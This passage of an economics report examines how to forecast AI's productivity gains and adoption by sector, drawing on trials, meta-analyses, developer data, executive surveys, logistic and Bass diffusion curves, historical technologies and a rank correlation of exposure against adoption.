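Large companies will rarely let chance decide whether they adopt AI, and *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* calls experiments across firms "generally infeasible". The exceptions involve very small businesses, as in a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs that Imas summarises. Half got an AI business adviser based on GPT-4 and half got a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by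 roughly 15%, while weak ones did 8 to 10% worse.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested something other than access to AI. All 515 start-ups in their trial had AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice, as the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard explains in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

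The start-ups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times the revenue. They didn't want to hire more people than the control group did, and they sought 39.5% less outside investment. Both groups had the same tools, so the differences show the effect of knowing where to use AI, not the gain from AI itself.

The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical start-up gained. Suppose 90 firms in a control group of 100 earn $10,000 each and the other ten earn $100,000 each. If the top ten earned $271,000 each instead and the rest earned the same, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high. The start-ups were also young, and the programme lasted ten weeks. The blogger thinkingaides notes in *The Mapping Problem* that founders reported the outcomes weekly, and that the researchers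 say the findings may not carry over to established firms.

Interviews with larger companies suggest that reorganisation matters there too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies, and the interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces around AI. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't measure the gain. But if the interviewees are right, trials that give workers a tool and leave their jobs unchanged will understate what AI can eventually do for a sector.

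### From faster tasks to finished products

Gains usually shrink between the task a trial measures and the product a customer buys. Software is a good example because developers leave a record of every stage. They write code, save sets of changes (commits), submit them for colleagues to review (pull requests), and publish a new version (a release).

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

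| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

*From Demirer and colleagues.*

So coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

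Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and publish what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. With equal weights on the two inputs, a stage with this elasticity works as follows:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

With one unit each of code and review, output is 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but output would have a limit under any weights.

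This study isn't a randomised trial. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate all the gains, especially for coding. Demirer and colleagues found no such effect when they applied the same method to programming tools without AI. The data cover mainly public projects, so gains in software that companies build for themselves could differ. The drop from 180% to 30% is also specific to software, since a translator who delivers straight to the client, for example, has fewer later stages to wait for.

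Other evidence also shows modest effects on output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the US, but that developers' quarterly output had risen by only 3.6%. In office work, Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 7,137 workers at 66 organisations. Those who used an AI assistant spent about two hours less a week on email, but the researchers detected no wider change in how they divided their work. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, and saving it adds to output only if people use the time productively.

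### How much the results vary

In their meta-analysis *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined 1,161 estimates from 41 studies and concluded that generative AI raises productivity on a task by about 17% on average. The simple average of the estimates was 26% and the median was 15%.

The 17% average may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a gain. Small, imprecise studies then show larger effects than precise ones, since only their largest results reach statistical significance. One standard correction cut the average to 7.4%, while another left it at 16.7%. A forecaster who uses 17% should at least check whether the conclusion still holds at 7%.

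Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, looked only at programming. The 14 productivity studies they pooled used different measures, so they converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and non-AI groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The average g was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If the standard deviation of output is half of average output, a g of 0.33 means a gain of about 17%.

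Both meta-analyses report an I-squared of 99% or more, which means sampling error explains almost none of the variation between results. Nearly all of it comes from real differences between the studies, such as the task, the tool or how researchers measured output, so larger trials of the same kinds would not remove it.

To judge how big those differences are, a forecaster needs the standard deviation of the true effects, which I-squared doesn't provide. In the programming studies, this standard deviation is about 0.47, larger than the average effect. If true effects follow a bell curve, the effect in a new setting has a 95% range of about −0.6 to 1.3 and roughly a one in four chance of being negative. The much narrower interval of 0.09 to 0.58 describes the average over all settings, and forecasters who apply it to a single sector will be far too confident.

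The setting explained about a third of the variation in effects. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Neither of the last two was statistically distinguishable from zero, and only three studies took place in companies. The company estimate is still the better starting point for predicting gains in a sector, and it is about a quarter of the laboratory estimate.

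Maier and colleagues also found that the average barely changed as they added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. This is weak evidence about current agents, because a running average moves slowly and the studies go no later than 2025. Demirer and colleagues applied one method to several generations of tools and found much larger effects for the later ones.

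### From a trial to a sector

To turn a trial result into a forecast for a sector, multiply four factors:

cost saving = share of tasks affected × share of that work done with AI × time saved × labour's share of cost

Suppose AI can help with 30% of a sector's work, staff use it for 40% of that work, it saves 15% of the time when they do, and labour makes up 60% of the sector's costs. The saving is:

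0.30 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.0108, or about 1.1% of costs

A 15% gain in a trial can become a 1% gain across a sector even if the trial is correct. That 1% is still only a potential saving until firms cut hours or give people something equally valuable to do with the time.

The share of tasks should be a share of paid working time, because counting tasks gives a daily duty the same weight as a yearly one. Trials often report the percentage gain in output, which is larger than the percentage of time saved per task. A worker who completes 15% more tasks per hour spends 13% less time on each (1 − 1/1.15), and a 26% gain corresponds to a 21% time saving.

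The table varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges for tasks and time saved roughly match the exposure ratings and trials already described. The ranges for use and labour's share are only illustrative.

| Factor | Central value | Range | Cost saving over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.3% to 2.2% |
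| Time saved | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.21 | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.9% to 1.3% |

The share of suitable work that people do with AI is the least known of the four, and probably the one that will change fastest. Official accounts give labour's share, and researchers have estimated the other two many times. Adoption surveys mostly count users. Bick and colleagues' estimate that US workers spent 5.2% of their hours using AI would imply a share of about 17% if AI suits 30% of work (0.052/0.30). But someone can spend five minutes with AI on a job that used to take an hour, so the true share could be well above 17%.

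Differences in how much staff use AI can reverse a ranking of sectors based on exposure. If AI could help with half of the work in one sector and staff use it for a fifth of that, they do 10% of all their work with AI. If AI could help with only 30% of the work in another sector but staff use it for half of that, they do 15% of their work with AI. If the time saving and labour share are the same in both sectors, the less exposed one gains more.

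The formula assumes that AI has no effect on other work, although the Taobao trial found one. It also leaves out new services, such as the retailer's chatbot, and the cost of the AI and of checking its output. People also tend to use AI where it helps them most, so the saving on the work they choose may be larger than a trial's average over assigned tasks.

### Comparison with what executives report

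Executives' reports are a rough check on the size of the result. In the latest version of their survey, Baslandze and colleagues asked 734 US executives how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied gain in revenue per worker of 0.6% for 2025. Executives expected a gain of 1.8% for 2026.

These are gains per worker, so the comparable figure from the calculation leaves out labour's share of cost and is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.15, or 1.8%. The exact match is a coincidence, because the inputs were only examples. Still, the comparison suggests that a near-term forecast of 1 or 2% for a sector is plausible and that one of 15% would need strong evidence.

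The executives' answers also provide a ranking, though only of four broad groups. According to Imas's account of the survey, finance and high-skill services had gains of about 0.8% in 2025, while low-skill services, manufacturing and construction had about 0.4%. For 2026, executives in the first two groups expected gains of more than 2%. Those two groups also accounted for about three quarters of the 502,000 job losses expected, so part of their lead comes from planned cuts.

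Executives may be reporting gains that trials don't measure. In the survey, higher productivity had no clear link with using AI to cut labour costs, but was associated with using it to develop products and reach customers. A calculation based on time saved leaves those gains out. When asked directly about output per worker, the same executives gave higher figures than their answers on revenue and employment implied. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements, but the executives may also be overconfident, as the METR developers were about their own speed.

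### Sectors without trials

The main danger in ranking sectors by trial results is that researchers and companies choose where to run trials. They favour work where they expect AI to help and where output is easy to count, such as code changes, support chats and online sales. Coding was the most common subject in Coupé and Wu's collection, with 13 studies. At the retail platform, managers picked the workflows they considered most promising, and Taobao gave its agent only the chats that the agent was likely to handle well.

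*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that the firms willing to run field experiments tend to be large and well resourced, which leaves out the smaller workplaces where most people work. Large firms may gain more than others because they can afford to connect AI to their own systems. Early users may also have started with the most rewarding tasks. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) explains that if each further use of AI adds less than the one before, applying early adopters' results to everyone overstates the gain. Its tests use simulated data, so they don't settle whether returns diminish.

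These choices can exaggerate the gains in a tested sector and make an untested one look as if it has none. Suppose AI would save 5% of working time in each of two sectors. In one, companies test the best uses and report savings of 15%. In the other, nobody runs a trial, and a forecaster enters zero. The forecast then shows a 15-point gap between sectors that would save the same share of time.

Tests of AI agents, which help developers decide what to improve, are just as uneven. Imas cites a review of 43 such tests, which found that 88% of management work is digital but only 1.4% of the tests' content covers management work. For legal work, the shares were 70% and 0.3%. Much of what managers and lawyers produce is hard to count, because a good decision or an avoided dispute leaves no record like a merged code change. A sector with few trials can still have large gains in particular tasks,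 as health care did in the Swedish mammography trial (see the section on regulated sectors).

A forecaster can partly fill the gaps by applying trial results to individual tasks instead of whole sectors. Banks, insurers, retailers and hospitals all answer customers' questions, so the customer-support trials are relevant to each of them, provided the forecaster adjusts for how experienced the staff are and how standard the questions are. For untested tasks, the forecaster can take a starting range from the meta-analyses. This range should be wide, and its centre should be somewhat below the published average because the published trials come from favourable sites.

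## Projecting adoption from the curves of earlier technologies

Exposure ratings and trials can suggest where AI will help, but not when most of a sector's firms will use it. Forecasters usually estimate that date by fitting an S-curve to the adoption figures so far and extending it. The estimate depends heavily on the maximum share of firms they assume will adopt AI.

### The logistic curve

The most common S-curve is the logistic, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, describe as the traditional tool of diffusion research. It can be written as:

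adoption rate = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − T)))

K is the ceiling, and T is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Some researchers place the curve in time by its start instead, the date at which adoption reaches 10%. The speed is b. When b is 1 per year, adoption takes about four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and when b is 0.5, it takes about eight.

More simply, the speed determines the yearly growth in the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that eventually will but haven't yet. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same percentage every year, which is about 65% at a speed of 0.5.

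Economists explain the S-shape of adoption curves in two main ways. In the first, firms learn from other users, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows when few non-users remain. In the second, firms differ in how much they would gain, and more of them find the technology worthwhile as it gets cheaper or better. Under the second explanation, a price cut or a better AI model can speed up adoption even if firms don't learn from each other.

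### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass separated these influences in 1969, in a model that companies still use to forecast sales of new products. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give its main equation, which in words is:

new adopters per year = (1 − F) × (p + qF)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and new adopters are measured as a share of the same total. The innovation coefficient, p, is the rate at which firms adopt on their own initiative. The imitation coefficient, q, measures how strongly existing adopters raise that rate. The forecaster multiplies the shares by the market potential, which has the same role as the ceiling, to get numbers of firms.

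Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.5. At first, non-adopters take up the product at a rate of 1% a year. Once half of the eventual users have it, the rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 26% a year. New adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is 7.7 years here. If free trials raised p to 0.03, the peak would come after 5.3 years. If p were zero, the Bass curve would be a logistic.

Both models assume that nobody stops using the technology, but a firm can count as an AI user in one round of BTOS and not in the next. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model that subtracts users who stop. In the example, if 10% of users stopped each year, adoption would settle at about 80% of the market potential. Adoption could therefore level off at a low share in a sector where many firms try AI and drop it, even if nearly every firm is willing to try it.

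### Why hybrid corn spread faster in some places

Long before economists asked which sectors AI would transform first, they studied why a technology reaches some places sooner than others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each state and in smaller districts. The curves summarized the differences between areas in three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it spread and the share at which it levelled off. He found that profit explained much of the variation in all three.

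*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had hybrids on 10% of their corn land by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. The South's lag was at least partly due to supply, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets.

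The speed of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed almost everywhere, so farms with high yields gained more corn per acre. A farm getting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10, while one getting 20 gained only 3 to 4. Farms with more acres of corn also had more to gain.

The ceilings differed for the same reason. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt used hybrids on nearly all their corn land. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, use had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

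A forecaster can treat sectors like Griliches's districts. The start of adoption in a sector would depend on when suppliers offer AI products that fit its work. The speed would depend on how much a typical firm gains, and the ceiling would depend on the share of firms for which AI is worth its full cost. The forecaster can then estimate the ceiling without relying on the curve, by identifying which firms would lose money on AI.

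When Griliches fitted his curves, farmers in the Corn Belt had almost finished switching to hybrid corn, so he could see where adoption was levelling off. His success therefore doesn't show that early figures can reveal a ceiling. He also warned that better hybrids would raise the ceilings. He later wrote that he was not entirely happy with a curve driven only by time and had tried a version in which adoption depended directly on profitability. That version would suit AI better, since AI's price and quality change so quickly.

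### How fast earlier technologies spread

Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, collected adoption figures for several technologies. The last column of the table gives the speed of a logistic curve through each pair of figures, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

| Technology | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | Share of manufacturing horsepower | 9% in 1909 | 53% in 1929 | 0.12 |
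| Computers at work | Share of employed adults | 24.6% in 1984 | 49.8% in 1997 | 0.09 |
| AI | Share of US firms (BTOS) | 17.3% in November 2025 | 24.6% in October 2026 | 0.50 |

*Historical figures from Goldschlag, and AI figures from Kent Applied.*

The share of firms using AI in October 2026 was the same as the share of workers using computers in 1984. Half of workers were using computers 13 years later. At that speed, half of firms would be using AI in late 2039.

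AI has so far spread almost six times as fast as computers did, but the measures exaggerate the difference. A factory had to convert half its machinery to reach 50% on the electricity measure, whereas a firm counts as an AI user once one employee drafts an advertisement with a chatbot. The estimate of AI's speed is also based on less than a year of data.

Industrial robots spread far more slowly. The first one started work in 1961, and by 2021 only 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots.

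### Which sectors led, and whether AI follows their order

Robots were most common in transportation equipment, where 31% of establishments had them in 2021. Car plants probably led because they repeat the same welds and lifts thousands of times a day. AI has spread in almost the reverse order, with manufacturing behind office-based sectors.

Computing is a closer match. Zhao's (赵) *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”*, a Chinese account of a Goldman Sachs research note, lists professional services, wholesale trade, transport and finance among the industries that invested early in information and communications technology (ICT). They probably invested early because they handled large numbers of orders, shipments and accounts. Professional services and finance are also near the top for AI adoption. But wholesale trade's rate was only 13% at the end of 2025, below the 18% for all firms.

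The electricity figures cover manufacturing as a whole, so they can't show which industries led. Even a breakdown by industry would leave out banks, law firms and most of the other businesses that now use AI the most.

The order in which sectors adopt a technology therefore seems to depend on the kind of work it does, so a forecaster who copies the order from an earlier technology has to choose one that does similar work to AI. The 2017 ranking of sectors by AI use is a safer guide, because it correlates at 0.89 with the 2025–26 ranking.

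### Why early figures can't fix the ceiling

BTOS used the same question from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026. According to Kent Applied's record, the share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% over those 46 weeks.

The first projection assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. In November 2025, 17.3% of firms used AI and 82.7% did not, a ratio of 0.209. By October 2026 the ratio was 24.6/75.4, or 0.326, which is 1.56 times as high. It must grow by a further factor of 3.07 to reach 1, the ratio at 50% adoption. At the same pace, that would take about 116 weeks, so adoption would pass 50% at the end of December 2028.

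If only 60% of firms will ever use AI, the ratio of firms using it to firms that have yet to adopt it is 17.3/42.7 in November and 24.6/35.4 in October, a rise by a factor of 1.72. For half of all firms to use AI, the ratio has to reach 50/10, or 5, which at that rate takes until the end of 2029. If only 40% of firms will ever use AI, adoption never reaches 50%.

| Assumed ceiling | Speed per year | Rate in mid-April 2026 | Rate in October 2027 | Rate in October 2028 | Passes 50% |
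|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 20.6% | 35% | 47% | End of 2028 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 20.6% | 34% | 42% | End of 2029 |
| 40% | 0.84 | 20.8% | 31% | 36% | Never |

All three curves go through the first and last figures. In mid-April, about halfway between those figures, the curves differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. The BTOS rate often moves by more than that from one survey to the next. Even in October 2027, the first two curves will be less than 1.5 points apart.

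More surveys from the same period don't show which ceiling is right. The adoption rate, averaged over successive 12-week periods, rose by 1.0 percentage points, then 1.9, then 2.5. The curve with a 100% ceiling implies rises of about 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, and the one with a 40% ceiling implies 1.9 each time. Adoption sped up more than any of the curves would predict, so b may be rising. If b stayed at its value between the last two periods and the ceiling were 100%, adoption would pass 50% around July 2028.

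A temporary lull in adoption can also look like a ceiling. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart in which AI use at firms with at least 250 employees appeared to peak at about 14% and slip to 12%. That series used the old, narrower survey question. With the new question, use at firms of this size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. This rise doesn't rule out a ceiling of 40% for all firms, because large firms are under 1% of the total. The ceiling depends mainly on how many very small businesses find a use for AI.

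The measure matters as much as the ceiling, since adoption is already above 50% in the St. Louis Fed's payment data.

### Curves for a single sector

Sector figures are noisier than national ones, so dates projected from them are less stable. In health care and social assistance, the BTOS rate rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same 46 weeks. With a ceiling of 100%, a logistic curve through those two figures passes 50% in April 2028. But both figures are unusual, and using the averages of the first six and last six surveys instead moves the date to autumn 2029. The same change moves the national date by only about two months.

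Giving every sector the national adoption speed doesn't solve the problem. With a shared speed of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100%, a sector at 33% adoption should gain about twice as many points a year as one at 12%. But Goldschlag reports that in November 2025, firms in manufacturing and wholesale trade, where adoption was lower, expected gains of 5 to 6 points over the following six months, compared with about 3 in professional services and finance. Perhaps the leading sectors are closer to their ceilings, or firms in the others were too optimistic.

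### Published speeds for AI

Published adoption curves for AI differ widely in speed. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, projected the spread of AI agents in five US technology regions. They gave San Francisco a speed of 0.85 and a ceiling of 92%, and New York a speed of 0.48 and a ceiling of 78%. They drew on business surveys and regional data to choose these values, but did not fit them to a series of adoption figures.

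The outside estimates that Gupta and Kumar treat as limits are much further apart. The lower speed, 0.25, comes from McKinsey's figures on AI adoption by companies worldwide. The higher speed, about 2.1, comes from a projection by the research firm Gartner for AI agents in business software. Adoption would take about 16 years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling at the lower speed and about two years at the higher speed.

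A published adoption speed is hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling it assumes and what it measures. In the BTOS example, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 40% raised the speed by two thirds, even though the data stayed the same. Gupta and Kumar's New York curve implies that deployment had reached about 48% by October 2026, nearly twice the national BTOS rate. That seems high, because their curve covers only AI agents, while BTOS counts any kind of AI.

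### From adoption to productivity: the J-curve

S-curves plot the number of users, so they don't show how much each one uses a technology. Fink and colleagues cite earlier research in which the logistic curve stopped fitting once researchers accounted for intensity of use. The gap between adoption and intensity of use is large for AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

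Productivity can lag much further behind. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics (cited in an essay on AI by the wealth manager HB Wealth, 2026). The productivity J-curve is one explanation. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes five of them off their normal jobs for a year to redesign how it works. Output falls by about 5% while hours stay the same, and the statistics don't count the new procedures as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the five return, everyone works in the new way, and productivity rises above its old level. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

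Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs estimated this curve for computing in July 2026 by comparing US industries over time. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peng found a small drag on productivity growth for the first four years and statistically significant gains only after eight. The effect peaked in year 12 at about 0.6 percentage points. Lichtenberg counts from ChatGPT's release in 2022, which puts the first clear gains from AI in about 2030 and the peak in about 2034.

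According to Zhao, however, the 0.6 points is the effect of raising ICT investment by one percentage point of an industry's capital stock. The delay would therefore be counted from when each sector invests. A sector that makes its main investment in AI in 2026 would see clear gains in about 2034 and a peak in about 2038. The estimate is also for a single technology, and a gain can exist before it is large enough to be statistically significant.

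Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s. Many uses, especially the internet, had little value until enough other people had joined. Above all, every dollar spent on ICT hardware required at least another $1.70 of spending, about two thirds of it on software and databases and the rest on reorganising work. Firms did not reorganise on a large scale until the mid-1990s.

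The industries that eventually gained most from computers were those that invested most in redesigning work, not those that adopted computers first or spent the most on hardware. A ranking of sectors by AI adoption could therefore be accurate about where AI is used but still wrong about which sectors gain most in productivity.

Goldman's ranking of industries for early gains from AI combines four measures: past reliance on information technology, AI adoption, AI exposure, and how much firms have reorganised work since 2022. Information and data processing ranks first with a score of 1.97, followed by professional services (1.48), film and sound (1.21) and insurance (1.09). Because it counts past reliance on information technology, the ranking will tend to resemble the one for computing. Reorganisation is only one of the four measures, although Peng's history suggests it mattered most. Zhao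 adds that productivity in these industries was already growing faster than elsewhere, so a forecaster should look for growth above each industry's own trend.

Most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed have seen no productivity effect so far. This fits the flat early part of a J-curve, but it would also fit a technology that never has much effect, so it can't confirm that gains are coming.

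### Whether AI will follow the old timetable

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than computers or electric motors did. Most firms already have the computers and internet connections it needs, and staff can give it instructions in plain language. Basic use also takes little initial investment, since a small firm can start with a monthly subscription. Griliches cites research by the economist Edwin Mansfield showing that how fast diesel locomotives, mining machines and other industrial innovations spread depended largely on their profitability and the size of the initial investment.

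AI also lacks some of the obstacles that delayed computing. Zhao reports that the cost of using AI models is falling much faster than the price of personal computers did, and that a firm can benefit from AI without waiting for others to adopt it. Chatbot subscribers also often get improved models automatically, whereas a factory owner who installed a motor in 1909 had to buy another to get a better one.

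Fink and colleagues found some evidence that newer technologies are adopted faster, using data on 31 technologies in 139 countries. They estimated the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country as 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. But the lag was 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power, so newer technologies are not always faster. The sharpest speed-up, among technologies invented after 1990, is based on three generations of mobile networks. Differences between technologies explained about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries, so a forecast can depend largely on which earlier technology the forecaster chooses for comparison.

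In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a slower timetable. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They don't treat the delays as fixed. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they want to know whether trials can be made faster too. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

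Reports from companies support them. Executives told Peck (2026, *AI's anti-change agents*) that most companies have given workers access to AI but haven't worked out what to do next. Mollick (2026, *The Organizational AI Gap*) describes small teams that have become ten to a hundred times more productive without a similar gain across their companies, because nobody has worked out how to coordinate the rest of the firm around them. These are executives' accounts rather than measurements, but Goldman's data are consistent with them. Investment in AI hardware is rising faster than ICT investment did at the same stage, while investment in reorganising work seems to be rising more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some of the investment in reorganisation, since a survey by the Atlanta Fed implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on software, training, reorganisation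 and similar items in 2026.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon and still take ten years to reorganise. AI's own recent figures are a better guide to its adoption than how fast computers spread, a pace AI has already far exceeded. Peng's timetable is a reasonable slow scenario for productivity. Better AI could shorten it if agents do some of the work of connecting systems and redesigning processes, which was the slowest part last time. An early sign would be a sector spending heavily on reorganisation, followed by productivity growth clearly above the sector's own trend before 2030.

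## Comparing the rankings and explaining where they disagree

Exposure scores, business surveys and worker surveys all rank information, finance and professional services near the top, but they differ on most other sectors. Trials have found large gains in retail, which ranks low on exposure and adoption.

### The methods side by side

The exposure scores in the table come from *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, which covers every NAICS sector. Firms' adoption rates come from LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs*, which lists 17 sectors from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) data that the Census Bureau released on 7 May 2026. Rates have risen since then, but using a single release keeps the sectors comparable. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows only that fewer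 workers use AI in health care and retail than in finance and professional services.

| Sector | Task exposure (0 to 1) | Firms that use AI | Workers who use generative AI | Closest trial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 0.584 | 33.9% | 63% | Customer support: about 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Professional services | 0.548 | 37.0% | 62% | Consultants: 25% faster on tasks that suit AI |
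| Information | 0.545 | 39.7% | 70% | Software developers: 26% more tasks completed |
| Education | 0.495 | 34.7% | – | – |
| Manufacturing | 0.454 | 16.4% | 40% | – |
| Real estate | 0.435 | 24.4% | 58% | – |
| Construction | 0.397 | 12.3% | 43% to 51% | – |
| Wholesale trade | 0.386 | 17.7% | 48% | – |
| Health care | 0.350 | 21.9% | Below 62% | Mammography: more cancers detected |
| Retail trade | 0.289 | 14.3% | Below 62% | Online shop: 16.3% more sales from a chatbot |
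| Accommodation and food | 0.239 | 8.4% | 21% | – |

*Worker figures are for November 2025, from Allen, except for construction, where the range covers three quarters. A dash marks a cell without a comparable figure.*

Readers can't use the last column to rank sectors, because the results measure different things, such as speed, sales and cancers found. The customer-support result comes from a software firm and is in the finance row only because banks and insurers do similar work.

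### Scores based on job advertisements

The exposure scores describe advertised jobs, which can differ a lot from the jobs people hold. The researchers sampled 9.4 million US online job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each advertisement, and another classified each task as E0, E1 or E2. A sector's score is the average over its advertisements, so jobs with high staff turnover get extra weight.

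Suppose a restaurant chain employs 100 cooks, who score 0.05, and 100 managers, who score 0.60. The average over jobs is 0.33. If cooks stay for one year and managers for ten, the chain advertises for 100 cooks and 10 managers a year, and the average over advertisements is 0.10.

Jobs that firms fill without advertising online get no weight. If a mining company advertises for engineers but finds its drilling crews by word of mouth, its score will be too high. Scores also vary by seniority, with advertisements for senior jobs averaging 0.582, compared with 0.426 for junior jobs and 0.381 for those in between.

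The rating instructions also lower some sectors' scores by assigning E0 to hands-on care, decisions that require professional credentials, and anything that needs robotics or heavily customised AI. Health care's low score therefore partly reflects a rule the researchers chose.

Firms may also change their job advertisements because of AI. The average exposure of advertised jobs fell from 0.415 in early 2022 to 0.378 in 2023, before partly recovering. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from changes in which jobs firms advertised and 39% from changes in the tasks listed for comparable jobs. If firms stopped listing tasks that AI now does, the sectors that adopted AI fastest would come to look less exposed. Rising interest rates may also explain the decline, since advertisements for highly exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT's release.

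### The rank correlation between exposure and use

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. The calculation uses the squared difference between each sector's ranks on the two measures.

| Sector | Exposure (rank) | Firms that use AI (rank) | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
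| Finance and insurance | 0.584 (1) | 33.9% (4) | −3 | 9 |
| Professional services | 0.548 (2) | 37.0% (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Information | 0.545 (3) | 39.7% (1) | 2 | 4 |
| Education | 0.495 (4) | 34.7% (3) | 1 | 1 |
| Utilities | 0.483 (5) | 16.4% (10.5) | −5.5 | 30.25 |
| Manufacturing | 0.454 (6) | 16.4% (10.5) | −4.5 | 20.25 |
| Real estate | 0.435 (7) | 24.4% (5) | 2 | 4 |
| Mining, oil and gas | 0.398 (8) | 6.8% (17) | −9 | 81 |
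| Construction | 0.397 (9) | 12.3% (13) | −4 | 16 |
| Wholesale trade | 0.386 (10) | 17.7% (8) | 2 | 4 |
| Other services | 0.378 (11) | 9.5% (14) | −3 | 9 |
| Administrative and waste services | 0.377 (12) | 18.5% (7) | 5 | 25 |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.350 (13) | 21.9% (6) | 7 | 49 |
| Arts and recreation | 0.338 (14) | 17.3% (9) | 5 | 25 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 0.292 (15) | 7.6% (16) | −1 | 1 |
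| Retail trade | 0.289 (16) | 14.3% (12) | 4 | 16 |
| Accommodation and food | 0.239 (17) | 8.4% (15) | 2 | 4 |

*Exposure from *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, and BTOS rates from LendingTree. Utilities and manufacturing tie for tenth place in use, so each gets a rank of 10.5.*

The squared differences add up to 298.5. With n = 17 sectors, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × 298.5 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 1,791 / 4,896 = 0.63

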